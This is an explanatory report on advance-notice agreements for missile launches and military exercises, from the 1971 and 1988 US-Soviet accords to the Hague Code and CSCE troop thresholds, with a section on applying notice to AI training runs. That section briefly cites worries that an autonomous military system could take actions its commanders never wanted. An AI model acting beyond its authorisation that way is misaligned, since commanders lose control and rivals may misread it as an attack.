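# Advance notice of dangerous military activities, and whether it could work for AI

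## What advance notice is and how it can prevent a crisis

Advance notice, which diplomats also call prior notification, is a message telling another state about a permitted activity before it begins. Since the early 1970s, rival governments have promised to notify each other before missile tests, large military exercises and dangerous activity at sea. These activities are lawful and mostly routine, but to another state they can look like the start of an attack. A state that gives notice says when and where the activity will take place, and then goes ahead with it.

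Suppose a radar crew sees a long-range missile rise out of a rival's territory. In the first minutes of flight a test and an attack can look the same, and the crew must report a judgement to their superiors before the track shows which it is. Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War*, a Cold War essay, that people had once expected several weeks of diplomatic manoeuvre before a war, but missiles had cut that period to less than 15 minutes. Hallam (2016), a disarmament campaigner, estimates that a missile commander or a defence minister would have around six minutes, within a range of zero to ten. Both figures are rough because flight times vary with the launch point and the weapon, but the time available is a matter of minutes. If the rival sent a message the day before with the date, launch area and area of impact, the crew can check whether the track matches it. Without a message,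 they have only the track and whatever they and their superiors already believe about the rival.

### How notice differs from a ban, a limit, a hotline and an accident report

An advance notice agreement requires a state to announce an activity beforehand but doesn't ban or limit the activity. The state that receives the notice has no veto, and the state that sends it on time has met its obligation even if the recipient objects. Diplomats therefore class notice as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals without limiting their weapons. Observation and hotlines are other examples. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines these measures to include steps a state takes alone, so a state can start announcing its tests before any other has promised to reciprocate.

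A red line is an act that an agreement forbids outright. One agreement can contain both red lines and notices. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices around the world, describes the accord that India and Pakistan signed in 2005. Each country must announce its ballistic missile tests to the other, and neither may let a test missile cross the border.

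Advance notice tells the other side about a planned activity before it happens. Leaders use a hotline when something has already alarmed them, and accidents can be reported only after they occur because they are unplanned. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war requires reports of some unexpected events and advance notice of some planned ones. Article 3 obliges each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 obliges each side to notify the other in advance of planned missile launches that will extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

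Anyone who drafts a duty of notice has to settle a few points. The notifiable activity is the one that the agreement allows but requires a party to announce. The threshold is the size or type of activity at which the duty begins. Article 4 sets its threshold by type, so the Soviet Union did not have to announce the launch of a missile that stayed over Soviet territory. The lead time is the minimum time between the notice and the start of the activity. Because weather and faults delay tests, drafters also need a launch window, the span of days within which an announced launch may take place without a new notice. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches, for example, has a lead time of 24 hours and a window of four days. Verification is how one party checks that another's notices are true and complete.

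Most of these parts already appear in a working paper that the United States gave to disarmament negotiators in Geneva on 12 December 1962, which is reproduced in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963). The United States suggested that a notice of military activity give its type, the rough size of the units, the start and end dates, and the locations or direction of movement. For major activities it proposed seven days' notice where practicable, with word of any change as soon as possible. It wanted notices to be official and in writing, so that the recipient could trust their origin and avoid the vagueness of a spoken message. It also wanted them sent directly from one state to the other to avoid delay, though a central office might supplement the direct route.

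### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1963 hotline

That paper came six weeks after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the idea was older. President Kennedy's disarmament programme of September 1961 included advance notification of military movements and manoeuvres, and Soviet negotiators proposed notice of substantial movements in July 1962. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet measures were inseparable from Moscow's larger programme for general disarmament, so advance notice had to wait for agreement on the whole programme. The crisis gave both governments a reason to pursue it without waiting.

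The Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly the two leaders communicated and how easily one side's forces could frighten the other. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took more than eleven hours to translate, transmit and deliver, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, puts the delay for a diplomatic letter at up to 24 hours. On 27 October an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes Khrushchev asking Kennedy the next day whether such a plane could not "be easily taken for a nuclear bomber". Advance notice could not have covered the incursion, because nobody had planned it. It needed a quick explanation, which the two governments had no fast way to send.

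The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a remedy within eight months. On 20 June 1963 their delegates in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which set up a teletype link for use in an emergency. The link went into operation on 30 August (Stanley Center, 2020). Each government agreed to run the part on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Messages travelled over a wire circuit, with a radio circuit as backup. The Americans had preferred teletype to the telephone because a poor line or a wrong translation could cause an error. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward", which is about right. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to keep the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet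 movements in the Mediterranean.

The hotline could not replace advance notice, though. The 1962 American paper had urged governments to reserve such a link for emergencies because other uses would reduce its value, and a scheduled missile test is not an emergency. On 16 August 1963 the American delegate, Charles Stelle, grouped advance notification of major military movements with the new link and an exchange of military missions as measures against "unintentional war" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Second Meeting*, 1963). The superpowers did not commit to announcing missile launches until 1971, and then only launches towards each other. The Cuban missile crisis explains why they wanted such measures, but the terms came out of the strategic arms talks of the Nixon years.

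### What a notice can do

The most obvious use of advance notice is to keep a rival from reading a harmless event as an attack. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes Cold War risk reduction largely as an effort by the superpowers to remove ambiguity from developments that the other side might have considered dangerous or provocative. The stated purpose of their 1988 launch agreement was to lower the risk of war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident", according to the joint statement reprinted by FAS. For notice to work, the testing state's officials must know their own schedule and send the message, and the office that receives it must pass it to the warning crew before the launch. The crew must then match the track to the message, and their superiors must believe the match. Governments hope to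 avoid false alarms like the one in 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile.

The 1962 American paper, in the report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, distinguished two errors. The state that starts an activity may misjudge how its rival will react, and the rival may mistake the activity for something else. The paper argued that in both cases officials rely not only on the information they have, but also on their own experience, their view of the overall balance of forces, and the intentions they attribute to the other side. A notice corrects the information but does less to reduce suspicion, at least the first time.

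Repeated notices may do more than any single one. Accurate notices over many years show the recipient how often its rival normally tests, from which sites, and how far ahead it sends word. A launch from an unfamiliar place, or a season without messages, then stands out. Direct evidence for this benefit is thin. Alberque and colleagues note that compliance information remains largely confidential, and outsiders cannot see what analysts make of the messages. They can see that the channel has lasted. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) examines the permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange arms control notices. It credits them with turning routine messages into an institutional habit, and with keeping a line open after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when other contacts became sparse. Handling routine messages regularly also lets staff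 find out before a crisis whether the equipment works.

Notices can also protect third parties, since a spent rocket stage may fall on an airliner's route or a fishing ground. States therefore publish warnings to pilots and ships that mark off a hazardous zone for a stated period. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 made such warnings part of US-Soviet practice, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2023) describes their purpose there as limiting the hazards of missile tests. The warnings are less useful to a rival's radar crew because, as Alberque and colleagues point out, they mark the area without disclosing the nature of the hazard. A pilot needs to know only where not to fly, but a radar crew needs to know whether a rising object is a missile and who launched it.

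### An illustration with invented numbers

The figures below are hypothetical and illustrate how a warning crew should reason about a notice, or the lack of one.

Suppose that one detected launch in 10,000 is an attack on the crew's own country and the rest are tests. The rival announces 98% of its tests. It would also send a false notice before 10% of its attacks, hoping to pass the missile off as a test. Out of a million detected launches, 100 would be attacks and 999,900 would be tests. The rival would announce 979,902 of the tests and fail to announce 19,998. It would send a false notice before 10 of the attacks and no notice before the other 90.

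Of the 979,912 announced launches, 10 are therefore attacks, or about 1 in 98,000. Of the 20,088 unannounced launches, 90 are attacks, or about 1 in 223. The same track on a crew's screen is about 440 times more likely to be an attack if the launch was not announced.

In general form, let *p* be the share of launches that are attacks, *c* the share of tests that the rival announces, and *f* the share of attacks that it disguises with a false notice. Then:

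- the chance that an announced launch is an attack is *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*c*);
- the chance that an unannounced launch is an attack is *p*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Receiving a notice multiplies the odds of an attack by *f*/*c*, here about 0.1, while receiving none multiplies them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*), here 45. The crew's starting odds are higher in a tense week than in a quiet one, so a missing notice raises them by more.

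| Tests announced | Attacks with a false notice | Announced launch is an attack | Unannounced launch is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 223 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 98% | 100% | 1 in 9,800 | never |

If the rival announces only half of its tests, a missing notice is weak evidence of an attack. An unannounced launch is then an attack about once in 5,600 cases, less than double the risk the crew assumed before considering notices. If attackers always send a notice, receiving one is no reassurance, because an announced launch is an attack about once in 9,800 cases, almost the same as the starting assumption of 1 in 10,000. In theory an unannounced launch would then be perfectly safe, since every attacker would send a notice, but no sane commander would rely on that.

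As the first row shows, an omitted notice raises alarm, and it raises more alarm the more reliable the sender usually is. With 98% compliance, one harmless test in fifty goes unannounced, and the chance that an unannounced launch is an attack is 1 in 223. With 99.9% compliance, such scares are much rarer, but each is far worse because the chance of an attack is about 1 in 12. Occasional lapses by a careful state therefore frighten its rival, while habitual lapses make the notices much less informative. A state that accepts the duty to give notice needs an office that can do so every time, and it needs the hotline or another fast way to explain any lapse.

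Both weaknesses have real examples. Alberque and colleagues report that India and Pakistan each complain of launches that the other should have announced and did not, which is a low *c*. They add that the two countries' accord allows several launches within one window, which can deepen the fear of a surprise attack under cover of a test. That is a worry about *f*. A Russian notice from 2024 fits the model less neatly. Russia told the United States in advance that it would launch its Oreshnik missile, which then struck Ukraine. The launch was an attack, though not on the state that received the notice. Presumably the notice was useful to Washington because it let the United States rule itself out as the target. Ukraine got no such benefit, and a duty between two rivals to give notice does not promise that benefit to any other state.

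### Why AI raises a similar question

A similar duty for artificial intelligence would cover training runs and deployments. A training run is the computation by which a developer builds an AI model or substantially improves one. Its size is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether inside the developer's company or for outside users. Use inside the company counts because a model can do consequential work there before anyone outside knows it exists.

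A rival state might fear a training run because it cannot see what the run will produce. At best, it may know that a large data centre is busy. CNAS argued in 2021 that governments may find it harder to judge one another's strength as military capability moves into software, though it said that AI used for intelligence work could make this easier. It also described how a government that believes its rival is about to field a powerful system may cut short the testing of its own, and how the rival, seeing this, may do the same. Each then causes the hasty deployment it feared, and both put untested systems into service.

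The fear about deployment is what the system will do once it is running. CNAS worried that an autonomous military vehicle in a contested area might follow its programming into an action its commanders never wanted, and that fighting between machines could move too fast for humans to control. The other state would have trouble telling a malfunction from an order, a problem similar to the radar crew's. CNAS wrote before today's large general-purpose models, which a developer can deploy for many purposes at once. A notice that gives only the date of a deployment may therefore leave a rival guessing about how the model will be used.

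AI training also differs from a missile launch in a way that affects the arithmetic above. A radar crew can see a launch, compare its track with the notice, and tell when no notice was sent. A rival may never detect a training run, in which case a missing notice raises no alarm. A run can last for months, which leaves more time for questions, but someone would first have to provide a way to detect runs before a missing notice could serve as a warning.

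## Writing a duty to announce missile launches

The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988 is still the usual model for launch notices. Russia and China copied parts of it in 2009, and in August 2026 a group of 41 governments called for every state that launches long-range missiles to give the same 24 hours' notice. The 1988 agreement has six short articles. Negotiators had tried narrower wording before it, and in 2000 their successors signed an agreement for a much broader system, which never operated.

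### The 1988 text, article by article

Article I of the United States and Soviet Union's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) requires each party to notify the other at least 24 hours before any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). This includes tests that stay within the launching country's own territory. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and it must go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

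The article doesn't define the minimum range of an intercontinental missile. Soviet and American negotiators had already settled on 5,500 km in earlier arms treaties and could take the figure for granted. Drafters without that shared history would have to include a definition.

Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. A party that postpones the launch within those days or cancels it does not have to send another notice.

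For a launch from land, Article III requires the sender to name the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a body of water, such as a sea or bay, or a quadrant (a 90-degree sector covering about a quarter of an ocean). Submarines survive by hiding, and this looser rule lets a navy announce a test without revealing the submarine's position. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area, either of its boundary points or of the centre of a circle with a stated radius, but may make the area as large as it likes.

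The remaining articles govern the agreement itself. Article IV provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" but sets no schedule. Article V leaves obligations under other agreements untouched, so the 1971 duty to announce launches towards the other party still stands. Under Article VI, the agreement took effect on signature, has no end date and allows either party to withdraw after 12 months' written notice. A government that announced its withdrawal during a crisis would still have to notify its rival of launches for another year.

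No article provides for verification. Both states had satellites and radars that could detect a long-range launch, so each could compare what it saw with what the other had announced.

### A specimen notice

Suppose the US Navy plans to fire a Trident missile from a submarine in the Atlantic. Such tests are routine. The Navy carried out four off Florida in September 2025, according to Lendon (2026), in *China conducts rare submarine-launched ballistic missile test, angering Pacific neighbors*. A notice under the 1988 agreement might look like the one below, which uses a hypothetical layout, dates and coordinates.

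| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From and to | Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, Washington, to its counterpart in Moscow | Article I |
| Time of sending | 10 March 2027, 14:00 GMT | Article I (at least 24 hours ahead) |
| Activity | Launch of a submarine-launched ballistic missile | Article I |
| Planned date | 12 March 2027 | Article I |
| Launch area | Atlantic Ocean, north-west quadrant | Article III |
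| Impact area | Circle of 60 nautical miles' radius centred on 10°00′ S, 12°00′ W | Article III |

The notice expires at the end of 15 March if 12 March counts as the first of the four days, or at the end of 16 March if the count starts the next day. A drafter could remove the doubt by requiring the sender to state the last valid day.

If bad weather delays the launch until 14 March, Washington sends no further notice. It also sends none if the Navy cancels, so Moscow may learn of a cancellation only when the window closes without a launch. Article II makes no such exception for early launches, so if the Navy decided to fire on 11 March, Washington would have to send a new notice at least 24 hours before.

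Moscow's warning crew could do little with the launch area, since a quarter of the Atlantic is roughly 20 million square kilometres. The impact area is far more useful, because once a missile's engines stop, its path depends mostly on gravity and the crew can calculate where it will land. They can then check whether that point is inside the announced circle or somewhere else, such as near Moscow. The notice doesn't give the hour of launch, the model of missile or the purpose of the test, but the crew doesn't need these for the check.

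### Which launches to cover

The two governments took 17 years to extend the duty from launches towards each other to all long-range launches. The 1971 duty came from an American proposal during the strategic arms talks. Alberque and colleagues report that the Soviet side had pressed for other measures, including safeguards against unauthorised launches and joint action against attacks by third parties. The 1971 wording did not cover launches that stayed within a country's own borders, which left a large gap because the Soviet Union had room to fire an ICBM a long way over its own territory.

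SALT II, the strategic arms treaty of 1979, would have closed part of that gap. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Article XVI of the treaty required notice "well in advance" of multiple ICBM launches, and of single ICBM launches planned to go beyond national territory. A single launch planned to stay within national territory would still have needed no notice. This distinction made some sense because an attacker would probably launch many missiles at once, but a crew could still have seen an unexplained ICBM rise from a rival's territory. The clause didn't cover submarine-launched missiles either, although Alberque and colleagues describe it as if it did. "Well in advance" would also have left room for argument about whether a notice was late. The clause was never tested, because President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of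 Afghanistan.

In 1982 President Reagan proposed advance notice of all ICBM and SLBM launches, whatever their direction, and of launches of land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused to discuss such measures separately from a final arms treaty, and the talks broke off the following year over American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. When negotiations resumed, both sides wrote very similar launch notice clauses into the draft of START, the treaty that would cut their strategic forces.

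According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the American side suggested in mid-May 1988 taking the clause out of the unfinished START treaty and signing it separately. On Sunday 29 May the Soviet side accepted and handed over a draft very similar to the American one, and the foreign ministers signed two days later. They could move quickly because negotiators had already worked out the clause in the START talks. Because the launch agreement was separate and has no end date, it outlasted both START I, which expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, which expired in February 2026.

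The final text left out the intermediate-range missiles that Reagan had proposed to include. In a treaty of December 1987, the two governments had already agreed to eliminate ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, so a duty to announce their launches would soon have had nothing to apply to. That treaty collapsed in 2019, and since then the launch agreement has had a gap because it does not require notice when these missiles are launched.

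START I, signed in 1991, repeated the duty to announce launches and required more detail. It expressly included ICBMs and SLBMs that carried objects into the upper atmosphere or space. The sender also had to name the type of missile and describe its telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts in flight. The description covered the radio frequencies, the form of modulation, and whether the sender would encrypt or otherwise conceal the data. The radio frequencies were of no use to a warning crew, but they helped the other party's analysts record the flight and judge what the missile could do. These additions helped verify a treaty that limited missiles, and they ended when the treaty did.

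### The broader system that never ran

A crew can learn from a notice what a rival plans to launch, but it still relies on its own sensors to see what the rival has launched. Russia's warning system was in poor shape after the Soviet collapse, and the false alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995 added to the worry about it. In *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches*, Clinton and Yeltsin (1998) therefore promised to continuously exchange data from both countries' warning systems. They also agreed to examine a system of launch notices that other states could join.

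In June 2000, the United States and Russia signed an agreement to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share warning data around the clock. On 16 December they signed another, creating a system of notices before and after launches. Bleek (2001) wrote in *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* that this system would help supply the center with early-warning information.

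The December agreement fixed several weaknesses of the 1988 text. It extended coverage to ballistic missiles that travel more than 500 km and to space rockets, which look much like missiles as they climb. The sender had to give notice between 30 days and 24 hours before a four-day launch window opened. The 30-day limit would have prevented a state from announcing a whole season's launches at once. The sender could extend the window with an hour's notice and put several launches in one message. It also had to report each launch within 48 hours, so that the recipient could close the notice.

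None of it took effect. Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* describes years of dispute over who would bear taxes and legal liability at the center. A settlement in 2005 seemed to clear the way, but lawyers were still working on details when Russia released the building site for another use. Russian officials also told the magazine that they would not proceed while Washington planned anti-missile bases in Poland and the Czech Republic, a condition that American officials said Moscow had never mentioned to them. The Bush administration cared more about missile defence than about shared warning. In 2010 the two governments were discussing the center again and hoped it might help them cooperate on missile defence, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010). They gave up after Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range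 missiles.

Missile defence was probably the larger obstacle, since Russia kept raising the American interceptors and governments can usually settle a tax dispute when they want the building. But the drafting made matters worse. The December notices needed little more than a message service, which the two countries already had, but the negotiators tied them to a center that needed a site, money and agreement on liability, so the notices stalled when the center did. Under the 1988 agreement, messages went through offices that already existed, and no later quarrel gave either side a reason to stop sending them.

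### Three other ways to write the duty

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended the duty to announce launches beyond the two largest nuclear powers. The countries that coordinate export controls on missile technology drafted it and opened it to all members of the United Nations. It is a political commitment and, according to NTI, has no inspections or sanctions. Qatar became the 145th state to subscribe in March 2024, so the figure of 154 in one passage of the study by Alberque and colleagues is a mistake. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not subscribed. Subscribing states are expected to announce the generic class of the missile or space rocket, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that the code sets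 no deadline and does not firmly define the missiles it covers.

India and Pakistan needed something stricter, because their test ranges are close to each other's territory and a missile can cross the border within minutes. Their 2005 agreement requires 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window opens. It also sets distance limits to support the ban on cross-border flights. A test missile may not fly within 40 km of the boundary or land within 75 km of it, and neither state may put a launch site within 40 km of it. A crew that sees a missile inside those limits therefore knows something is wrong, even if the launch was announced.

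Under the 2009 agreement between Russia and China, the duty to announce a missile launch depends on its direction. Most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russia, and Russia wanted notice of them. China therefore announces missiles with a range above 2,000 km that it launches to the west, north-west, north or north-east, and Russia does the same for launches to the east, north-east, south or south-east. Both announce their space launches in every direction. Alberque and colleagues doubt that direction still matters much, because in 2021 China tested a system that could reach Russia even when launched away from it. The Americans and Soviets removed the same weakness from their own rules in 1988.

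| | US–Soviet, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Russia–China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All ICBM and SLBM launches | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without a firm definition | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea | Ballistic missiles above 2,000 km range in listed directions; all space rockets |
| Lead time | At least 24 hours | No fixed minimum | At least 72 hours before the window | Between 24 hours and 30 days |
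| Window | 4 days | Stated by the sender | 5 days | 14 days |
| Content | Planned date, launch area, impact area | Generic class, window, launch area, direction | Launch window, with public warnings to pilots and ships | Category, date, time and launch area; impact area for missiles; report within 48 hours after launch |
| Channel | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Dedicated platform; Austria acts as secretariat | Foreign ministries and high commissions | Confidential exchange between the governments |
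| Exemptions | None | None in the text | Cruise, surface-to-air and anti-satellite missiles; launches from submerged submarines | Launches in other directions; two covered missile launches a year |
| Status | In force, no end date | 145 subscribing states | In force, renews automatically | Extended to December 2030 |

Under the Russia–China exemption, each side could withhold notice in exceptional cases during the first five years, and could withhold notice of two ballistic missile launches a year after that. The clause probably made the agreement easier for two secretive militaries to accept, but it gives the recipient less information. Suppose a state makes 20 covered launches a year and announces all but two, or 90%. With the other figures from the earlier illustration unchanged, an unannounced launch is an attack about once in 1,100 cases, compared with one in 223 when the state announced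 98%. A missing notice therefore loses most of its value to the recipient, even though the rival has kept every promise.

### Whether states have sent the notices

The 1988 agreement has the best record. Russia stopped carrying out New START on 28 February 2023, but its foreign ministry said that October that it was still announcing missile launches to the United States. In April 2025 the State Department reported that the launch agreement remained in force independently of New START. Neither side has publicly accused the other of missing a notice since New START expired on 5 February 2026, and in August 2026 the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium wrote that both had been fulfilling the launch agreement. This record rests on official statements and a lack of public accusations. The lack of accusations is some evidence of compliance, because Washington has publicly accused Moscow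 of breaking other arms agreements.

Russia's warning before it struck Ukraine with the Oreshnik missile in November 2024 was voluntary, which makes it weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia had sent the warning 30 minutes before the launch, and that it had no duty to do so because the missile was of intermediate range. He was right about the text, since Article I covers only ICBMs and SLBMs. The Oreshnik belongs to a class of missile that both countries had agreed to eliminate shortly before they signed. If it had counted as an ICBM, 30 minutes' notice would have breached the 24-hour rule. Russia chose to use a channel that the agreement had kept open. Had the notification system of December 2000 come into force, its lower threshold would have covered a missile of this class, and Russia would have had to give a full day's notice.

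Compliance with the Hague Code has been worse, partly because one government waited for another. The United States subscribed in 2002 but said it would send notices only when the joint system with Russia was working, which never happened. Russia began sending its own notices in 2004 and stopped on 1 January 2008. Foreign officials told Arms Control Today that Moscow said it stopped because other members had rejected its proposal to make the notices more optional and some were not sending any. Throughout, the two countries kept announcing their ICBM and SLBM launches to each other under the 1988 agreement, so it was mostly other countries that went without notices.

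In May 2010, the United States changed course and promised notice of commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of ICBM and SLBM launches, according to a note reported by the Associated Press in The Moscow Times. The note didn't specify which missile tests the United States would leave out. It began sending notices in June, and diplomats expected Russia to resume its own. Because subscribers keep the messages confidential, outsiders can't tell how fully either country has complied since.

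The complaints that Alberque and colleagues heard from senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad between 2022 and 2025 include some about tests of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles. Some of the complaints may concern launches that the agreement never covered, since it leaves out missiles fired from submerged submarines. It also didn't cover the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, because that was a cruise missile. To a country that detects a launch it wasn't told about, the missing notice looks the same whether the other side broke the agreement or the agreement didn't apply.

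### China's voluntary notices

China accepted a 24-hour deadline in a 2009 agreement with Russia, which the two defence ministers have since extended by ten years (China's State Council, 2020). China has never accepted such a deadline with the United States. The closest the two have come is a 2014 memorandum on announcing major military activities, which is non-binding and does not oblige either side to announce anything in particular.

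Geography partly explains why China agreed to notify Russia of launches but not the United States. China's tests often fly towards Russia and rarely towards the United States, and American tests in the Pacific don't threaten Chinese territory. Alberque and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Advance notice might tell American intelligence when and where to point its sensors. China also launches many missiles, more in 2021 than the rest of the world combined, and may not want to draw attention to the number. Chinese officials also fear that safer encounters would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. China has also long been secretive about its launches. When it signed the agreement with Russia in 2009, Li Daguang of China's National Defense University called missile launches "core state secrets", according to RFE/RL, and presented the agreement as a sign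 of a special relationship.

China has nevertheless announced its long-range tests into the Pacific. On 25 September 2024 it fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the ocean, its first such test there since 1980, after notifying what it called relevant countries. According to press reports, these included the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. Alberque and colleagues think China feared how its neighbours would react to such an unusual launch. They hoped the episode might lead to a formal agreement with Washington.

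The next launch, on 6 July 2026, gave little support to that hope. A Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, and New Zealand said it learned of the plan two hours beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026). An American official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, AsiaOne reported in *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). The State Department asked China for a regular notification arrangement covering all intercontinental-range missile and space launches, and said the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already committed to one, according to ul Khaliq and Gokce's *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (2026).

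On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments took the complaint to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Their text, which Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), calls for at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM, SLBM and space launches. Its list of what each notice should contain comes from the Hague Code, and its deadline comes from the older bilateral practice. Since the code has no deadline, the signatories were in effect asking China for more than they had committed to under the code.

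China's ambassador, Li Chijiang, said that the Hague Code did not bind China, which had never signed it, and that China's notice had been a gesture of goodwill, Global Times reported in *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). He added that China had carried out only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states. That figure makes sense only if he meant full-range flights into the Pacific, because China regularly tests ICBMs over its own territory. He also accused the United States of neglecting its own duties. That charge has some basis, because the United States sent no Hague Code notices for eight years, but it has been sending them since 2010.

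Two hours' notice may be enough to prevent a false alarm if the message reaches the warning crew and gives an impact area. It is much less useful to a small Pacific state that has to warn fishing boats, and it leaves no time to question a vague notice before the launch. Voluntary notice has clear advantages for China, which can choose which countries to tell, how much to say and how late to say it, and breaks no promise if it says nothing next time. The United States can't infer much from China's silence, because China hasn't promised to announce its launches and there are only two recent Pacific tests by which to judge its habits.

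## Setting size thresholds for military exercises and sending observers

A missile launch is easy to identify, but it is less clear which military exercises should require notice. Armies train every day, and a platoon on a rifle range differs from an army corps crossing a river mainly in size. Governments that want warning of each other's exercises therefore have to set the threshold as a number of troops. If the number is too high, a rival can assemble a dangerous force without telling anyone, and if it is too low, governments receive more notices about routine drills than anyone has time to read.

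In 1975, the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) first agreed on a size threshold for giving advance notice of military exercises, which they set at 25,000 troops. Members later lowered it to 13,000 and then to 9,000. The CSCE was a Cold War forum for NATO, the Warsaw Pact and the neutral countries, and it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995.

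### How the number fell

Most of the pressure for notice came from countries that had reason to fear large armies exercising near their borders. According to an American briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the smaller European countries urged the conference to adopt notice of manoeuvres and an exchange of observers.

The CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), signed in Helsinki, set weak rules on advance notice and observers. States were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, giving the purpose, the states taking part, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the rough dates. Notification rested "upon a voluntary basis". The host decided whether to invite observers, which ones, and what they could see. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 km of its frontier with another European participant,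 so most of the Soviet Union fell outside the scheme. Each government could decide whether to announce large troop movements that were not part of a manoeuvre.

The same states replaced this with a much firmer text, the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). It covers the whole of Europe, sets the threshold at 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and doubles the lead time to 42 days. The forces must form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, so large gatherings of unconnected small units don't count. Amphibious landings and parachute drops have a lower threshold of 3,000 troops, presumably because an attacker would use such forces first. The commitments are "politically binding", which means they are promises between governments rather than treaty obligations.

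The Stockholm Document also required states to invite observers to exercises of at least 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for a landing or parachute drop. One English copy gives 7,000 instead of 17,000. That must be an error, because the OSCE's German text has 17,000, and a threshold of 7,000 would have required states to invite observers to exercises they didn't have to announce.

The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* describes the threshold as the main East-West issue in the last three days of negotiations. NATO wanted a lower threshold but gave way, while the Soviet side lowered its figure slightly. NATO's military advisers thought the difference would hardly matter, and one Western negotiator told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that too much had been achieved to fail over a couple of thousand men. The difference did matter a good deal, because armies soon began to hold exercises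 just under the threshold.

The states lowered the thresholds again after the Cold War, when armies were shrinking and an exercise with 13,000 troops had become unusually large. They adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990, lowered its thresholds in 1992, added thresholds for other heavy weapons in 1994, and have not changed the main ones since. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, the current version requires notice of any activity with at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. A state must therefore give notice of an exercise with 250 tanks even if few soldiers take part.

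| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required from | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Landings and parachute drops | Count towards the total | 3,000 troops | 3,000 troops |
| Lead time | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |
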